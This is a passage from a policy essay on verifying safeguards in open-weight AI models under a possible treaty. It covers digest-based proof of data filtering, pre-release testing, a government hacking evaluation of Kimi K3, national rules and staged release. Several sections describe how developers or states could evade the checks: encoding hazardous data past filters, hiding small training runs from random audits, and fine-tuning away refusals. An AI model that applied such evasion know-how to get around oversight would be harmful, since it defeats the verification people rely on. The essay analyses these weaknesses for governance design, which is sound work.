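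Publication also solves the problem of making sure that the right model is evaluated, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties in checking another country's AI. For secret models, they suggest running the evaluation inside an enclave, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. With a released model, the testers can record a digest of the file they tested, and anyone can check that the published file matches it.

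Annex A is much harder to write. Biology has WMDP, an imperfect benchmark, and hacking has tests that a computer can score, but military planning has no comparable test. EdgeRunner's exams come closest, but they include first aid, which no treaty would forbid a civilian model to know. A performance standard could therefore cover a few weapons subjects fairly well but would barely cover most of what an army does with AI.

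### Proving that data were filtered

A treaty that named data filtering would need some way to check it without exposing the training data, which developers guard closely. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe several of the parts. Put together with ordinary cryptographic digests, they could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a digest of every document, combines them into one short code and deposits that code with the inspectors. Changing any document later would change the code.
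2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and deposits a digest of each saved copy.
3. In a data centre that both sides trust, inspectors run the agreed filter over the data. Only the number of flagged documents leaves the building.
4. The inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get the same result.
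5. After release, anyone can compare the digest of the last saved copy with the published file.

The developer never hands over its documents, and it cannot easily train on one collection and show the inspectors another. But the trusted data centre does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Detecting data and code designed to fool these checks is a more awkward problem, which Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved. A developer could translate or encode hazardous papers so that the filter missed them. The proof also has to start from random weights or from a model that inspectors have already checked. Kimi K3.1 Pro began as Kimi K3, so even a perfect record of its later training would leave out what Kimi K3 had learned.

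Random checks are also unlikely to catch a small amount of hidden training. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as much text as pretraining. If a developer hid that much training in one of 2,000 intervals, inspectors who repeated 100 intervals at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. For the frontier-size model, repeating 100 intervals would take about 625,000 H100-hours, six times the computing budget in the sample performance clause.

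Inspectors could check the filter at lower cost by interviewing the engineers who built it and then trying to restore the missing ability. A state has little reason to cheat at this stage, because it can later download the weights and train the model on the hazardous material itself.

### Why the check must come before release

A state that breaks an international obligation must normally stop the breach and repair the damage, if possible by restoring the earlier situation. These remedies would do little if a model were released without the required safeguards, because the state could order the developer to take the file down but could not reach the copies already downloaded. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b, for example, about 100,000 times a day.

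A developer can switch off a hosted model for every user after release, but no government could do that to published weights. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

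The usual threat of retaliation is also weak. When one party breaks a treaty, the others may suspend their own duties under it, but here that would mean letting their developers publish unprotected models too. A fine or compensation might deter a company but would not remove the model from a foreign ministry's computers.

The treaty would have to require a pause before release. The developer would deposit a cryptographic hash of the final weights, testers would begin work, and the developer could publish the weights only after the testers had reported. A duty to notify the other parties would only give them time to complain.

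### The test of Kimi K3

Governments have already assessed a model before the planned release of its weights, though they had no power to forbid the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the released model that was best at hacking as of June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which was to run code of its own choosing. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated company network, where Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for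 GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

Two governments' institutes assessed Kimi K3, a foreign company's model, within a week of its launch and published the results four days before the planned release. But they tested the model only as Moonshot served it, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. The assessment reports no fine-tuning, so it gives only a lower bound on what a converted Kimi K3 could do. If the institutes had found the model equal to the best closed models, they could only have warned people.

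The Chinese government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. The article infers that officials did not consider the open distribution of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

### What the text would miss

Someone will probably break any method that a treaty names, possibly before the treaty enters into force. A party could hardly get out of the treaty by pleading changed circumstances. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, generally allows that only for a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating now can foresee that safeguards will fail. It would be better to list the methods in an annex that is easy to change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties approve a technical change to an annex if the executive council recommends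 it and none of them objects within 90 days. The change normally takes effect 180 days after that approval is announced. This takes about nine months in all, which is fast for a treaty, but the best released model is only about three months behind the best closed models. A performance standard stays useful longer than a list of methods, because testers can use whatever attacks exist at the time of the test.

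The annex would not help with models that developers have already released. The treaty could record them as a baseline and exempt new models that add little to it. Some exemption is unavoidable, since no office could test every model on Hugging Face. But as with OpenAI's marginal test, the baseline should not rise each time an exempt model appears.

Developers in states outside the agreement could keep releasing models for anyone to download. If only the United States joined, a state looking for a model to convert would lose nothing, because the best released models are Chinese. If only China joined, that state would have to use an American model, which would be about 84 days behind in ability by Raschka's figures. The treaty should therefore not take effect until both have joined, and it would still be vulnerable to any third country whose developers caught up.

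The duty applies only when a model is published. This deliberately leaves out military models that nobody publishes, which is the largest omission. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A party could meet every clause above while training a military model from scratch. Unless the treaty forbade it, developers could also publish a filtered model and give the unfiltered one to their own army. Limiting secret models would require separate articles and the kind of chip accounting discussed earlier.

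Governments are not automatically responsible for what private companies do, but they are responsible for failing to take the steps they promised. If the treaty says that a party "shall take reasonable measures", whether it has breached the treaty depends on how hard it tried. "Shall ensure" comes closer to guaranteeing the outcome. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter than most, since it makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. A similar rule could suit released models, because few companies publish strong ones.

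A requirement for safeguards before release would not suit all governments equally. The Chinese government can stop a release. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, so it would have to pass a law before it could promise to "ensure" safeguards. Neither government can rule out theft or leaks, which is how Llama and Miqu both got out. A treaty could require developers to secure the weights of models still being tested, and treat a leak as a breach only if their security fell short.

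### Rules in late 2026

No rule now in force or under discussion in Brussels, Washington or Beijing makes an AI model's release depend on testing whether outsiders can restore a dangerous ability.

The European Union comes closest to requiring safeguards before release and checking them. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. It encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because nobody can monitor a model well once its weights are public. This is much like the state-of-the-art clause, but with a regulator behind it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission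 can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission considerable leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe, but it cannot recall weights that have already been released.

American policy has changed. The Biden administration's main report on the subject advised against restricting the wide availability of weights, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. By October 2026, the Trump administration had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did prevent such sharing, a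 test team with foreign members would be impossible.

SiliconANGLE mentions reports that the US Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has raised the possibility of sanctions. Either measure could reduce the companies' income and perhaps their willingness to publish models, but a foreign army could still download the models. Khawam thinks export controls can work if they are applied at the right chokepoints, and published weights are not one of them. Just Security argues that controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation is spread around the world.

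China's plans are more detailed. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos was one reason for the talks (background in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). By August, according to Cheung and Wang, officials were converging on three tiers. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

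The draft that followed on October 16 was less strict on open release than this suggested. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Technology that is already public, for example through open-source release, would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer or license any of these technologies abroad. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the ban would cover AI-driven generation of malicious code, and the restrictions would cover AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. But open-source release of AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which is granted more or less when the exporter files the form.

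On October 22 a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Exporters must mainly register the parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and its value. None of these concerns safeguards, and a public download has no single recipient or destination to register. But China now has an office that its developers report to before they publish. A treaty could add a safeguard test result to the registration form, which would be much easier than creating such an office.

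### What proposed agreements rely on

The proposals for international agreements discussed in earlier sections rely on measures other than safeguards in released models. Finke assumes a cap on the compute used to train a model. The cap would limit the capabilities of released models only for a time, because Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models trained under it. Scher and Thiergart examine three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for a large training run, and checking that model evaluations are authentic. Baker and colleagues rely on chips, monitoring devices and people.

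None of these plans depends on tamper resistance in a model's weights. The tamper-proofing that Baker and colleagues discuss is for chips and server enclosures. The omission is unsurprising, because all of these researchers take seriously the possibility that a state is determined to cheat, and no safeguard in the weights has withstood even far weaker opponents. The closest exception is the model locking in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which protects weights with encryption and approved chips.

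Some of the proposals are hard to combine with open release. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring every copy of a deployed model by using strong security to keep its weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch. Publishing the weights would make this monitoring impossible, so an agreement that needed it would have to forbid the release of the models it covered. They also suggest that developers could build models that refuse to help violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. If such a model were released, a state could try to remove that refusal along with the others.

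The most useful starting point is one of Baker and colleagues' sample rules, which would require developers to test how much a new frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. They would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. Publishing the weights is the widest form of deployment, so the rule could be extended to released models, which would mean testing them after fine-tuning as well as before. That is roughly the performance clause above. Baker and colleagues add that confirming a test score does not show that the test addresses the real danger, which would also be true of Annex A.

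### Releasing in stages

Under staged release, a developer widens access in steps, perhaps from its own staff to outside testers, then to paying customers, and finally to anyone who wants the weights. The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. It points out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that nobody can verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

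Releasing a model in stages is attractive because every stage before the last is reversible. OpenAI could withdraw its flawed update to GPT-4o because it controlled the only copies. Hosted access also lets outsiders find problems and gives software companies time to fix flaws the model can exploit. Z.ai's two weeks with selected security partners and Moonshot's eleven days with Kimi K3 were both such stages, though very short. Testers cannot learn from hosted access alone what fine-tuning would bring out, so at least one stage should give them the weights.

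Staging could support an agreement in a way that none of the technical safeguards has, because attackers cannot remove a compulsory wait by modifying the model file, however much fine-tuning improves. If developers had to wait 180 days between depositing the digest of a finished model and releasing it, and nothing else changed, the best released model would trail the closed frontier by about nine months instead of about three. Other governments could check compliance by comparing the deposit and release dates. The delay would not affect a state with its own frontier developer, and it would shrink if developers finished their models sooner or a non-party published first.

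A model that is already nine months old when it is released attracts less attention and fewer customers, and some companies might stop publishing models altogether.

### Sovereignty and free speech

During the wait, other countries could use the model only as a service, on its provider's terms. What happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June shows why a government might refuse to depend on such a service. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues for open technology because Europeans can host, audit and modify it without relying on a foreign provider. The same organisation wants release to depend on demonstrated safety, so independence and safety are compatible aims, but a treaty that slowed every release would make them somewhat harder to reconcile.

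Released models do not remove all dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models with Huawei's telecoms business and attributes the dependence to the products that Chinese companies sell around the models. Many governments may accept this dependence in exchange for free models. Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, and the next day Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity", according to the Atlantic Council. Xinhua reports that China would make technology exports easier for the organisation's members. A government that has just joined to get access to Chinese technology may see little reason to support a treaty that delays that access.

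Sovereign states also have the right to leave a treaty. If a treaty on released models allowed withdrawal on the four months' notice that Finke recommends, a departing state could publish everything it had held back as soon as the notice expired, and a later government could not undo the release.

American companies mostly support open release. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and others argue that closed systems create single points of failure, and that open weights let many more people find and fix a model's faults. The letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights Open Questions*. The signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company never advocated a ban, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities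 a public good. A treaty that covered only models with dangerous abilities might satisfy Amodei and some of the signatories, but they would still have to agree on which abilities are dangerous enough to cover.

In the United States, the harder objection is constitutional. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program, and the State Department refused permission under export rules. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the export restriction was an unlawful prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it is published. A rule barring developers from releasing weights until a government team approves looks similar.

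Unlike source code, a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an idea. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A treaty could not settle the question, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution.

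Those protections would affect the choice of clause. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. A twelve-week test might be too slow for a court that treated weights as speech, and a compulsory wait of 180 days almost certainly would be. A published score that a model must stay below would be easier to defend than "the state of the art", which leaves a lot to an official's judgement.
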